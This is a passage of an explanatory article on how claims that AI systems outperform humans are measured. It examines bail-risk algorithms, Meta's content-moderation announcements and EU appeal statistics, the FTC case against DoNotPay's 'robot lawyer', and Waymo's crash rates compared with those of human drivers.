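The method also assumes that the lenient judge was not unusually good at spotting people who would flee. The ten people whom that judge jailed stay in jail in the last row of the table, so the 12 failures depend on both the judge's decisions and the algorithm's, and the algorithm would get credit for any such skill.

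### Half a million cases from New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied the method to New York City. Their data cover 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, and they set aside about a quarter of these defendants for a final check. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

The algorithm combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It learned from defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records, but not their race or ethnicity. The team then used it to rank defendants whose cases were not in its training data.

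The judges and the algorithm disagreed most about the defendants with the highest predicted risk. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% predicted to be riskiest, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. A judge may know that a defendant is risky and still think jail too harsh, so these figures alone don't prove that the judges made mistakes. But if judges do know who is risky, stricter judges should differ from lenient ones mainly in jailing more of the riskiest defendants.

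To check this, the team sorted judges into five groups by leniency and compared judges who worked in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the second group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The second group could have drawn all the additional people it jailed from the 12% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only a third of them came from that 12%.

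The next table shows how much jailing additional defendants reduced failures to appear, starting from the most lenient group's decisions. The column for random choice is calculated from the release rates, since jailing 6.6 of every 82.9 released defendants at random prevents 8% of failures.

| Judges compared with the most lenient group | Extra defendants jailed, per 100 | Random choice | Judges | Algorithm |
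|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient group | 6.6 | 8.0% | 9.9% | 20.1% |
| All four stricter groups, average | 13.0 | 15.7% | 18.7% | 32.9% |

Stricter judges chose which extra defendants to jail only slightly better than random selection would have, while the algorithm's choices prevented about twice as many failures as random selection. The judges jailed 13.0 extra defendants per 100 to reduce failures by an average of 18.7%. The algorithm would have needed to jail 6.3 for the same reduction.

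The team also checked whether the most lenient judges had a special skill. If they did, the people they released should have behaved better than people with similar records whom stricter judges released. The team found no such difference.

#### Simulating a full replacement

The most widely quoted figures come from a broader simulation, in which the algorithm decides every case. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released 736, of whom about 113 failed to appear. The algorithm could release the same number with about 85 failures to appear, a reduction of 24.7%. Alternatively, it could release 846 defendants with the same 113 failures, which would cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%, a reduction of about 42%.

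This simulation needs outcomes for people the judges jailed. The team assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That assumption may be too optimistic if judges jailed them for good reasons that the records don't show.

Differences in leniency between judges limit how wrong this assumption can be. The most lenient judges released some of the defendants at each level of predicted risk, and the records show how those defendants behaved. Only the outcomes for the rest are unknown. In the worst case, where all of the rest would have failed to appear, the algorithm would still prevent about 14% of failures at the same release rate, or jail about 18.5% fewer people with the same number of failures. Some gain remains because much of it comes from jailing risky people whom the judges released, and their outcomes are known.

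A similar analysis of 151,461 people charged with serious crimes in 40 large American counties showed a smaller gain, with failures to appear and new arrests together falling by 18.8% at the same release rate.

### What judges see in the courtroom

A judge meets the defendant and may learn things that are not in the records, such as whether family members have come to court. Software that uses only the records could predict less accurately than a judge who uses this extra information well.

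Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether information from the courtroom helps judges make better decisions. They trained a second algorithm to predict, from the records alone, whether a judge would release a defendant, and then simulated releasing those whom the judges were most likely to release. The algorithm had no information about what happened in the courtroom, so it should have done worse than the judges if that information was valuable, but it did much better. On average, whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern also made their decisions worse.

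Some judges may still be exceptions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, some of the 62 judges did better than its recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though having such an address was a poor predictor of misconduct.

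Rambachan's 2024 analysis of the New York data supports the same conclusion. According to the review, at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's improved outcomes where such mistakes occurred, but the effect of replacing all their decisions was ambiguous and depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct. The case is therefore stronger for using an algorithm to correct particular mistakes than for having it make every decision.

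### What judges are trying to achieve

An algorithm can also beat judges at predicting one outcome because the judges have other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because New York law limits the judge to one question. They warn against making the same comparison for sentencing, where a judge also considers punishment, deterrence and remorse, and may give a low-risk murderer a long sentence for those reasons without having misjudged the risk.

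Judges deciding bail may care about more than court attendance, particularly violent crime. If so, an algorithm that reduced missed court dates by releasing violent people would be no improvement. In the simulation, the algorithm trained only to predict failure to appear also reduced new arrests by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%, at the same release rate. When trained to predict those three crimes instead, it reduced arrests for them by 57.3%.

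Judges may also want to avoid worsening racial disparities. Black, Hispanic and other minority defendants made up 88.9% of those jailed under the judges' decisions and 90.1% under the algorithm's. The team found that an adjusted ranking could lower the minority share of the jail population and still reduce both crime and jailing.

Other aims are harder to rule out. The judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the current charge was minor. Kleinberg and colleagues think these judges gave the charge too much weight. But the average stay in a New York jail was about two months, and some judges may have thought that too harsh for a minor charge, however likely the defendant was to miss a court date. The law doesn't provide for this reasoning, but we can't tell from the records whether judges used it.

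Judges also don't always choose directly between release and jail. They often set a sum of money as bail, and defendants who can't pay stay in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues count these defendants as jailed even though the judge may have expected them to pay, but they report that this choice made little difference. The judges in the comparison also had some help from a simple tool, a recommendation based on a six-item checklist.

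### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Dressel and Farid's participants predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime, but the labels recorded whether police arrested the defendant again. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest innocent people.

This would matter less if the errors were random, but arrests also depend on where the police are. Suppose 30% of the defendants in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and police catch half of the reoffenders in one and a quarter in the other. The recorded rates will be 15% and 7.5%. An algorithm given the neighbourhood will rate people from the first as twice as risky. As with the wrong word-sense labels, its measured ranking will improve because it repeats the errors in the test labels. A judge who correctly treats the two groups alike will score lower.

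More data can make a risk score worse at predicting crime while making it better at predicting arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that extra information can only help.

Failure to appear is a better label in this respect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend putting more confidence in studies that use it, because it depends less on police resources. That is a reason to put more confidence in the New York study's main result than in its results on new arrests or in either experiment with COMPAS. Failure to appear is still only a proxy for flight, since someone who forgets a court date counts the same as someone who leaves the country.

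### When judges actually receive the scores

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that judges always follow the algorithm when they estimate its gains, and they say that only a trial could reveal the real effect. The best trial so far, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a simpler tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses nine factors, covering age and criminal history, to score the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either release without a deposit or cash bail, which the defendant must pay to go free.

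Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The court commissioner deciding bail saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of them. Commissioners didn't have to follow it, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

Random assignment lets researchers compare the two halves despite the selective labels. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants, of whom 800 would return to court if released without a deposit. If officials release 700 of these 800 without a deposit when they don't have the PSA, and 720 when they do, they needlessly impose bail on 100 people in one half and 80 in the other. Researchers can find this difference of 20 without knowing that the true number is 800, as long as it is the same in both halves.

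In the trial, the PSA made no significant difference to either kind of error. Decisions agreed with its recommendation in 70% of cases when officials hadn't seen it and in 75.5% when they had. Officials imposed cash bail about equally often, in 25.2% and 25.6% of cases respectively.

The researchers also asked how the PSA would have done alone. Among cases decided without it, officials released 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail, and their behavior after release was recorded. In only 89 cases did officials impose cash bail when the PSA recommended release, so the outcome of release is unknown. The researchers could therefore calculate a best and a worst case for the PSA. Even in the best case, it would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the officials did. Llama 3, an open language model that is now long out of date, was also harsher than the officials when given the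 same information.

The Wisconsin comparison wasn't made at equal release rates, which may explain why its result and New York's seem to conflict. In the cases that officials decided without the PSA, it recommended cash bail for 36.5% of defendants, while officials required it for 25.2%. A tool with a stricter threshold will produce more needless bail even if it ranks defendants as well as officials do. The trial shows that following the PSA's recommendations as issued would have been a bad idea if needless bail does at least 1.63 times as much harm as a missed court date. It doesn't show that officials are better at judging risk. The tools also differ in that the PSA adds up a few factors, while the New York algorithm learned complicated patterns from hundreds of thousands of cases.

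Other evidence from actual use is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing declined over time.

A recommendation can also change decisions without improving anyone's predictions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied bail cases, some with an explicit recommendation and some without. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime. The effect could be large in New York City, where a newer tool recommended release without bail in 88% of cases between 2021 and 2023, according to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New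 York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*. If a court releases more people after adopting such a tool, researchers still have to find out whether judges have become better at choosing whom to release or only more lenient.

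## Content moderation and a "robot lawyer": claims without a published measurement

The studies of bail and reoffending reported enough counts for readers to recalculate the comparison, but companies that announce a better-than-human system often don't. A prominent example is content moderation, which means deciding whether a post breaks a platform's rules and should be removed.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has made several such claims. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said language models were beginning to operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". Meta didn't name the areas or give a score. In December, its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) said newer models had outperformed both human review and existing automation "in one test" of spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities.

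Meta (2026) reported in March that, in early tests, its newest systems could "catch two times more violating adult sexual solicitation content than our review teams" and lowered "the rate of mistakes by more than 60%". Adult sexual solicitation covers posts in which adults offer or ask for sex.

### What the announcement leaves out

Meta published a companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), on the same day. The table lists what the two pages report about this test.

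| Part of the claim | What Meta published |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The policy area, but not how many posts, from where, or how Meta chose them |
| Coverage | Nothing |
| Reference labels | Nothing about who decided which posts broke the rules |
| People | "Our review teams" on one page, "people" on the other |
| Conditions | Nothing about time per post, training or tools |
| Scores | Two ratios, without the scores behind them |

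The missing information about inputs could change the meaning of the claim entirely. If the system looked at twice as many posts as the review teams did, it would find about twice as many violations with no better judgment. This would still be useful to Meta, but it would be a claim about capacity, not accuracy. (Read strictly, "two times more" could even mean three times as many, though most readers will take it to mean twice.)

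Meta also reports on the same pages that an AI system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before. This result has a similar problem, because a comparison also needs the number of scams that people found and the system missed.

The "review teams" may be several different groups. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta has long paid moderators from outside companies such as Accenture. Meta also has its own specialists. A system that outperforms a contractor working through a long queue may not outperform a specialist with time to think.

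Coverage matters here as it did for house numbers. In 2025, Meta was using language models to clear posts from the review queue only when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rule. If the solicitation test worked the same way, people had to judge unclear posts that the system skipped.

### What counts as a mistake

Suppose a test includes 1,000 posts that break the rules. People catch 300 of them and wrongly remove 200 harmless posts. The system catches 600, but the number of harmless posts it removes depends on what Meta means by 60% fewer mistakes.

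| What counts as a mistake | People | System, after a 60% cut | Harmless posts the system removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each harmless post removed | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| The share of removals that are wrong | 40% | 16% | about 114 |
| Each harmless post removed or violating post missed | 900 | 360 | impossible |

In the middle row, people removed 500 posts, of which 200 were harmless, so 40% of their removals were wrong. Cutting that share by 60% leaves 16%. If the system removes *w* harmless posts along with the 600 violating ones, then *w* / (600 + *w*) = 0.16, and *w* is about 114.

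In the last row, the system can make at most 360 mistakes, but it misses 400 violating posts, so the claim would be false even if it never removed a harmless post. This result depends on the invented numbers. If people had caught at least 325 of the 1,000 violating posts and the system twice as many, a 60% cut in mistakes would be possible.

Meta probably didn't count missed posts, because its companion page describes the benefit as "protecting more people from wrongful enforcement". That still leaves two meanings, which differ most when human reviewers are already fairly accurate. Suppose only 10% of the reviewers' removals are wrong. They then remove about 33 harmless posts along with the 300 violating ones. If the system cuts that share to 4%, it removes 25 harmless posts along with 600 violating ones. Meta could then truthfully announce a 60% lower rate of mistakes, although the number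 of harmless posts removed has fallen by only a quarter.

Meta's reports show how much the choice of denominator can matter. In one report, Meta estimated that about one in ten of the posts it removed in the third quarter of 2025 broke no rule, and that these wrongful removals made up less than one in 1,000 of all posts.

#### Smaller figures for the average

Meta has since given much more modest results. It claims that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations, in a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The statement attributes these figures to "the latest tests", but both had already appeared in a June Financial Times report, which The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises.

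In the invented test above, a system that improved on people by these amounts would catch 330 violating posts instead of 300. It would remove 174 harmless posts if Meta counts wrongful removals, 176 if it uses the share of removals that are wrongful, and 113 if it also counts missed violating posts. All three meanings are possible this time, and the third now gives the fewest wrongful removals.

Judging by the average, sexual solicitation also seems to have been an unusually good result. If Meta averaged five policy areas equally, including a 60% cut for solicitation, the other four would average a cut of only about 1%. The systems could then be worse than people in some of those areas. This example only illustrates how an average can hide weak results, because Meta hasn't published the areas or their weights, and the systems may have changed between the tests.

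### Who decides whether a post breaks the rules

A system can score higher than reviewers only if the reference answers come from someone other than those reviewers. Before it deploys a system, Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". If their decisions served as the reference labels in the solicitation test, the result means that the system agrees with Meta's best reviewers more often than ordinary reviewers do. The test couldn't show that the system is better than the best reviewers, because any disagreement with them would be scored as the system's error.

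The system may also have scored higher by repeating reviewers' mistakes, as some systems did with word senses. The Decoder reports that the system's training data include past human decisions. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), another summary of the Financial Times report, adds that some of these decisions came from appeals.

Meta has described its labelling for a different measurement. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of removals that were right. To estimate it, people review a sample of removed posts. Two people may label the same post, with a third to break a tie, and Meta reports a 95% confidence interval. (The page's worked example gets the definition backwards, describing 98% to 99% of removals as "incorrectly identified".)

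Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, compared with above 90% and above 87% in the third quarter of 2025. The rise on Instagram is weak evidence for the new systems, since it came while they were taking over work from people. But the figures combine human and automated decisions, and precision leaves out violating posts that nobody removed. A platform can raise precision by removing only the most obvious violations, and Meta moved in that direction in early 2025, when it began requiring more confidence before a removal.

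Meta tracks the violations that stay up by estimating their prevalence, the share of what users view that breaks the rules. For adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement.

This figure depends heavily on the labels. In late 2025, the estimate for the same kind of content on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says it only "appeared to increase" because better-trained reviewers were labelling the samples differently. The rise was about as large as the fall on Facebook that is attributed to language models. The same report announced that Meta would use AI to help measure prevalence from its next reports onward, so the fall on Facebook may partly reflect a new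 way of measuring. If the models that measure violations resemble those that remove them, both could also overlook the same posts.

### Meta's reasons for replacing reviewers

heise online reports that by June 2026, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned to raise this to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The 90% refers to tasks, although the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies it to staff.

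Meta's case for the change rests partly on scale. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier methods covered around 80 languages, and Meta says it can add capacity in any language as needed. Where Meta has few reviewers for a language, the fair comparison may be with no review at all, and even a mediocre system could be an improvement. But language coverage doesn't measure how many of the system's answers are right.

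Meta also expects the systems to apply its rules more consistently across billions of posts. Two reviewers may disagree about the same post, and users reasonably object when one joke stays up and an identical one comes down. But if the software misapplies a rule, that consistency can spread the mistake across the whole platform before anyone notices. Meta reported that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

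Meta wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content. The best reason for this may be that it would spare people from looking at such content all day. That benefit would justify using a system that is only as accurate as the reviewers, or even slightly less accurate if Meta set a non-inferiority margin in advance. Under Meta's plan, people would still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

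#### The Oversight Board's response

The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, welcomed much of this. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, saw potential for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and less exposure of reviewers to harmful material. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that Meta would have to guard against bias and keep up with fast-moving crises.

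They urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and offered to assess the systems independently. An average over all posts wouldn't show these differences, because a system could make 13% fewer mistakes overall but many more in one language or during one war.

In October, the Oversight Board began a study of moderation with language models, which it announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system. It asked the public for evidence on, among other things, how such moderation compares with human reviewers and older software. Meta says it has already made this comparison. The Board's report could help settle how they compare if Meta lets the Board publish the counts.

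Some Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't, Harrison Dupré reports. Others had complained to the Financial Times that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejects both criticisms. Anonymous complaints are good evidence that particular mistakes happen, but they can't show whether the human reviewers made fewer.

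### What appeals in Europe show

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish data on their moderation, including indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Since July 2025, these reports have had to follow a common format, which the European Commission introduced because inconsistent reporting made platforms hard to compare.

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025, before the systems announced in March 2026. It uses the overturn rate, the share of automated removals that Meta later reversed, as its indicator of accuracy. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 10.7% in English and 20.6% in Spanish. The rates for all 24 languages are above the overall 4.1%, so the two sets of figures must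 cover different kinds of removal.

Meta cautions that not every reversal corrects an error, and that some errors are never reversed. The reversal rate also covers only automated decisions. Comparing them with human decisions would require the same rate for posts that people removed, ideally posts similar to those removed automatically.

The report's counts by policy area provide rough evidence on the question. Some areas rely mostly on automation and others mostly on people. The percentages in the table are calculated from those counts.

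| Policy area | Removals that were automated | Appeals that succeeded | Removals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Sexual solicitation and explicit language | 78% | 58% | 9.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 99% | 27% | 1.0% |

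In the two areas about sex, most removals were automated and more than half of the appeals succeeded. Facebook's older software may have been less accurate than its reviewers. The rules on sexual content may also be harder to apply, and the spam row shows that heavy automation can occur with few reversals. The figures suggest that there were many mistakes to eliminate in sexual solicitation, which may be why a new system could improve on it so much.

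Successful appeals also can't be converted into an error rate, because users choose which removals to contest. People appealed about 16% of the solicitation removals, and 58% of those appeals succeeded. If every reversal corrected a mistake and none of the other removals was wrong, 9% of all removals were mistakes. If the others were wrong just as often, the figure would be 58%. The truth is probably much closer to 9%, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but these data can't determine it. (Some appeals and reversals concern removals from earlier months, so even the 9% is approximate.)

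The same applies to the larger totals. In the first two years of the Act, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

In these cases the platforms reviewed their own decisions. The Act also lets users take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, judges whether decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms followed the platform's own rules. From April 2025 to March 2026, it found against the platform in 59% of the cases in which it could examine the post (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

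| Decisions by Appeals Centre Europe | Found against the platform |
|---|---|
| Posts the platform removed | 52% |
| Posts the platform left up | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | 35% |
| All 2,907 decisions after a review | 59% |

In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't provide the content and the user won by default. Counting these as mistakes would give platforms an error rate of 88%. Appeals Centre Europe rightly counts the two groups separately, because a missing post isn't evidence of a wrong decision.

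These data show that wrong decisions are common among the ones users dispute, and that platforms both remove posts they should keep and keep posts they should remove. The data don't separate decisions by language models from decisions by people, so they neither confirm nor refute Meta's claim. Meta could supply much of the missing evidence by publishing separate precision figures for language models and people, along with the share of violations each finds in the same random sample of posts.

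### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay, an American subscription service, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". Meta says it ran tests, but DoNotPay had not compared its product with lawyers, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising.

DoNotPay started in 2015 as a chatbot that helped people fight traffic tickets and later expanded into other legal matters. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company told customers they could sue for assault without a lawyer and "generate perfectly valid legal documents", and that it proposed to replace the legal industry with AI.

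In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC charged that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at the level of a human lawyer when it drafted documents and gave advice, and that it had not hired lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of the results. The company therefore had no score for either the AI or human lawyers.

DoNotPay agreed to settle, and the FTC's commissioners approved the final order 5-0 on January 16, 2025. The order requires the company to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Under the order, DoNotPay also can't claim in its advertising to match a human lawyer without adequate evidence. The order is in force, although the FTC's page on the case still lists its status as "Pending".

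A company that claims its chatbot performs as well as a lawyer must have evidence for the claim. DoNotPay's lack of any test was therefore a ground for the FTC's complaint, and the FTC didn't need to compare the chatbot with lawyers itself. This puts the burden of testing on the company, which can do it most easily. But the order doesn't require DoNotPay to publish its evidence, so a company in the same position could comply with a confidential test, and customers still wouldn't know which lawyers or tasks the test included.

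DoNotPay could have run a fair test by giving the same parking tickets and small claims to its chatbot and to several practising lawyers, then having other lawyers grade the documents without knowing who wrote them. It might also have tested customers working alone, since few people hire a lawyer over a parking ticket, but outperforming those customers would not be enough to justify the name "robot lawyer".

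### Accuracy duties in the EU AI Act

The FTC's order concerns what a company advertises, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to disclose accuracy even if they advertise nothing. Under Article 15, these systems must reach a level of accuracy appropriate to their purpose, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use.

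The Act doesn't require providers to compare a system's accuracy with people's. A provider can declare an accuracy of 94% without finding out whether the people who now do the work score 90% or 99%. The Act does require that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, but a provider can comply without measuring the overseers' accuracy.

The high-risk category includes many medical devices, as well as software that selects job applicants, scores people's credit or helps judges interpret the law. Ordinary content moderation and legal chatbots for consumers are not in it, so Article 15 would generally not have applied to Meta's system or to DoNotPay's.

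The duties for high-risk systems are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

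## Driverless cars: comparing crash rates with those of human drivers

A driverless car can't be scored for accuracy because driving has no set of correct answers to check it against. When a car slows for a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement, nobody can say whether slowing was correct, and several other responses might have been just as safe. Researchers therefore judge driving by its outcomes, usually crashes per million miles. They can compare driverless cars with human drivers on this measure because police and transport departments already collect crash and mileage figures for human drivers.

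Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
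|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts and intervals follow from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals treat the human rate as exact. This is reasonable with respect to chance error, since people drive billions of miles in these areas. The larger uncertainty is in how Waymo calculates the human rate.

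Waymo's researchers had found similar reductions in two peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 7.1 million miles and reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. These rates imply a reduction of 85%, though later accounts of the paper give 80%. The rate of 0.41 amounts to about three crashes, so counting one more crash would explain the difference. A follow-up in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

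The same pattern holds in the latest data. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with an expected 65. The smallest percentage reduction was in rear-end injury crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

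The next table gives injury crashes per million miles in each area.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rates in Los Angeles and Atlanta are nearly the same, but the reductions relative to the human benchmark are 65% and 87%, respectively. The benchmark varies much more between cities than Waymo's rate does, so it largely determines which city shows the largest reduction.

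### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company records only its own cars' miles, so the second figure is the fair comparison.

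The next step is to weight the human benchmark by where the robotaxis drive. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles in the centre. Their average across the city is 2.8. If robotaxis drive 70% of their miles in the centre, the rate for people driving the same mix would be 4.8. A robotaxi rate of 1.2 is 57% below the city average and 75% below the weighted benchmark. The weighting is fair as long as the centre's higher crash rate comes from its streets and not from who drives on them.

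Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison could make a taxi service that is busy in the evening look less safe than it is.

#### Crashes that nobody reports

Waymo must report even minor contacts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. People often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. If *u* is the unreported share, then

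ratio = Waymo's rate × (1 − *u*) / police-reported human rate.

Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles already includes the correction, so the police-reported rate is about 2.56. The table shows how the assumed share changes the result, with Waymo's rate fixed at 0.67.

| Injury crashes that go unreported | Human rate | Ratio | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 0.26 | 74% |
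| 20% | 3.20 | 0.21 | 79% |
| 32% | 3.77 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 0.13 | 87% |

The correction adds eight percentage points to the reduction, but Waymo's cars still do much better than human drivers without it. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit each city. The airbag comparison avoids this problem because it uses no correction, and it still shows an 82% reduction.

The correction for unreported crashes matters far more for minor crashes. Waymo's page gives the unreported share of property-damage crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Correcting for the first figure would multiply the police-reported count by 2.5, and correcting for the second would multiply it by 3.3. This is a good reason to concentrate on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

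### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers lowered Waymo's count instead of raising the human one, by reading the company's description of each incident and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

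Of 372 driverless Waymo incidents, 64 passed this test or might have. That gives Waymo a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%) than the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. If Teoh and colleagues had counted all 372 incidents, Waymo's overall rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human rate.

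The result therefore depends on their judgment, but it would hold even if they had misjudged many incidents. Waymo's rate would have matched the human rate only if they had counted 203 of the incidents, more than three times as many as they did. Across all companies, police were involved in some way in 16% of the incidents they judged too minor to report. If the same share applies to Waymo and all of those incidents should have counted, its rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

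Teoh and colleagues also found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times. For human drivers the two numbers are equal by definition. Waymo's cars were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than people's, although chance could explain that difference. The data therefore don't support some critics' suspicion that cautious robotaxis brake abruptly and cause others to hit them.

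#### Two benchmarks for San Francisco

The IIHS study and Waymo's page differ most on San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers Waymo's figure only to 4.56, so most of the gap has other causes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city. They did not weight the streets, and they note that the 2024 mileage data may contain an error.

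Waymo's benchmark probably represents the streets its cars used more closely. But comparing Waymo's current rate of 0.67 with a benchmark of 1.27 gives a reduction of 47% instead of 90%. Waymo's rate is still lower, even though this comparison doesn't adjust for unreported human crashes. However, the size of the reduction in San Francisco is much less certain than the interval for all five cities might suggest.

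### Who supplies the data

Most of the data on Waymo's cars comes from Waymo. Teoh and colleagues did their analysis independently of the company, but they used its mileage figures and crash descriptions. Two of them had also written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers. Waymo welcomed the study, saying it "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses" (Streetsblog USA, 2026).

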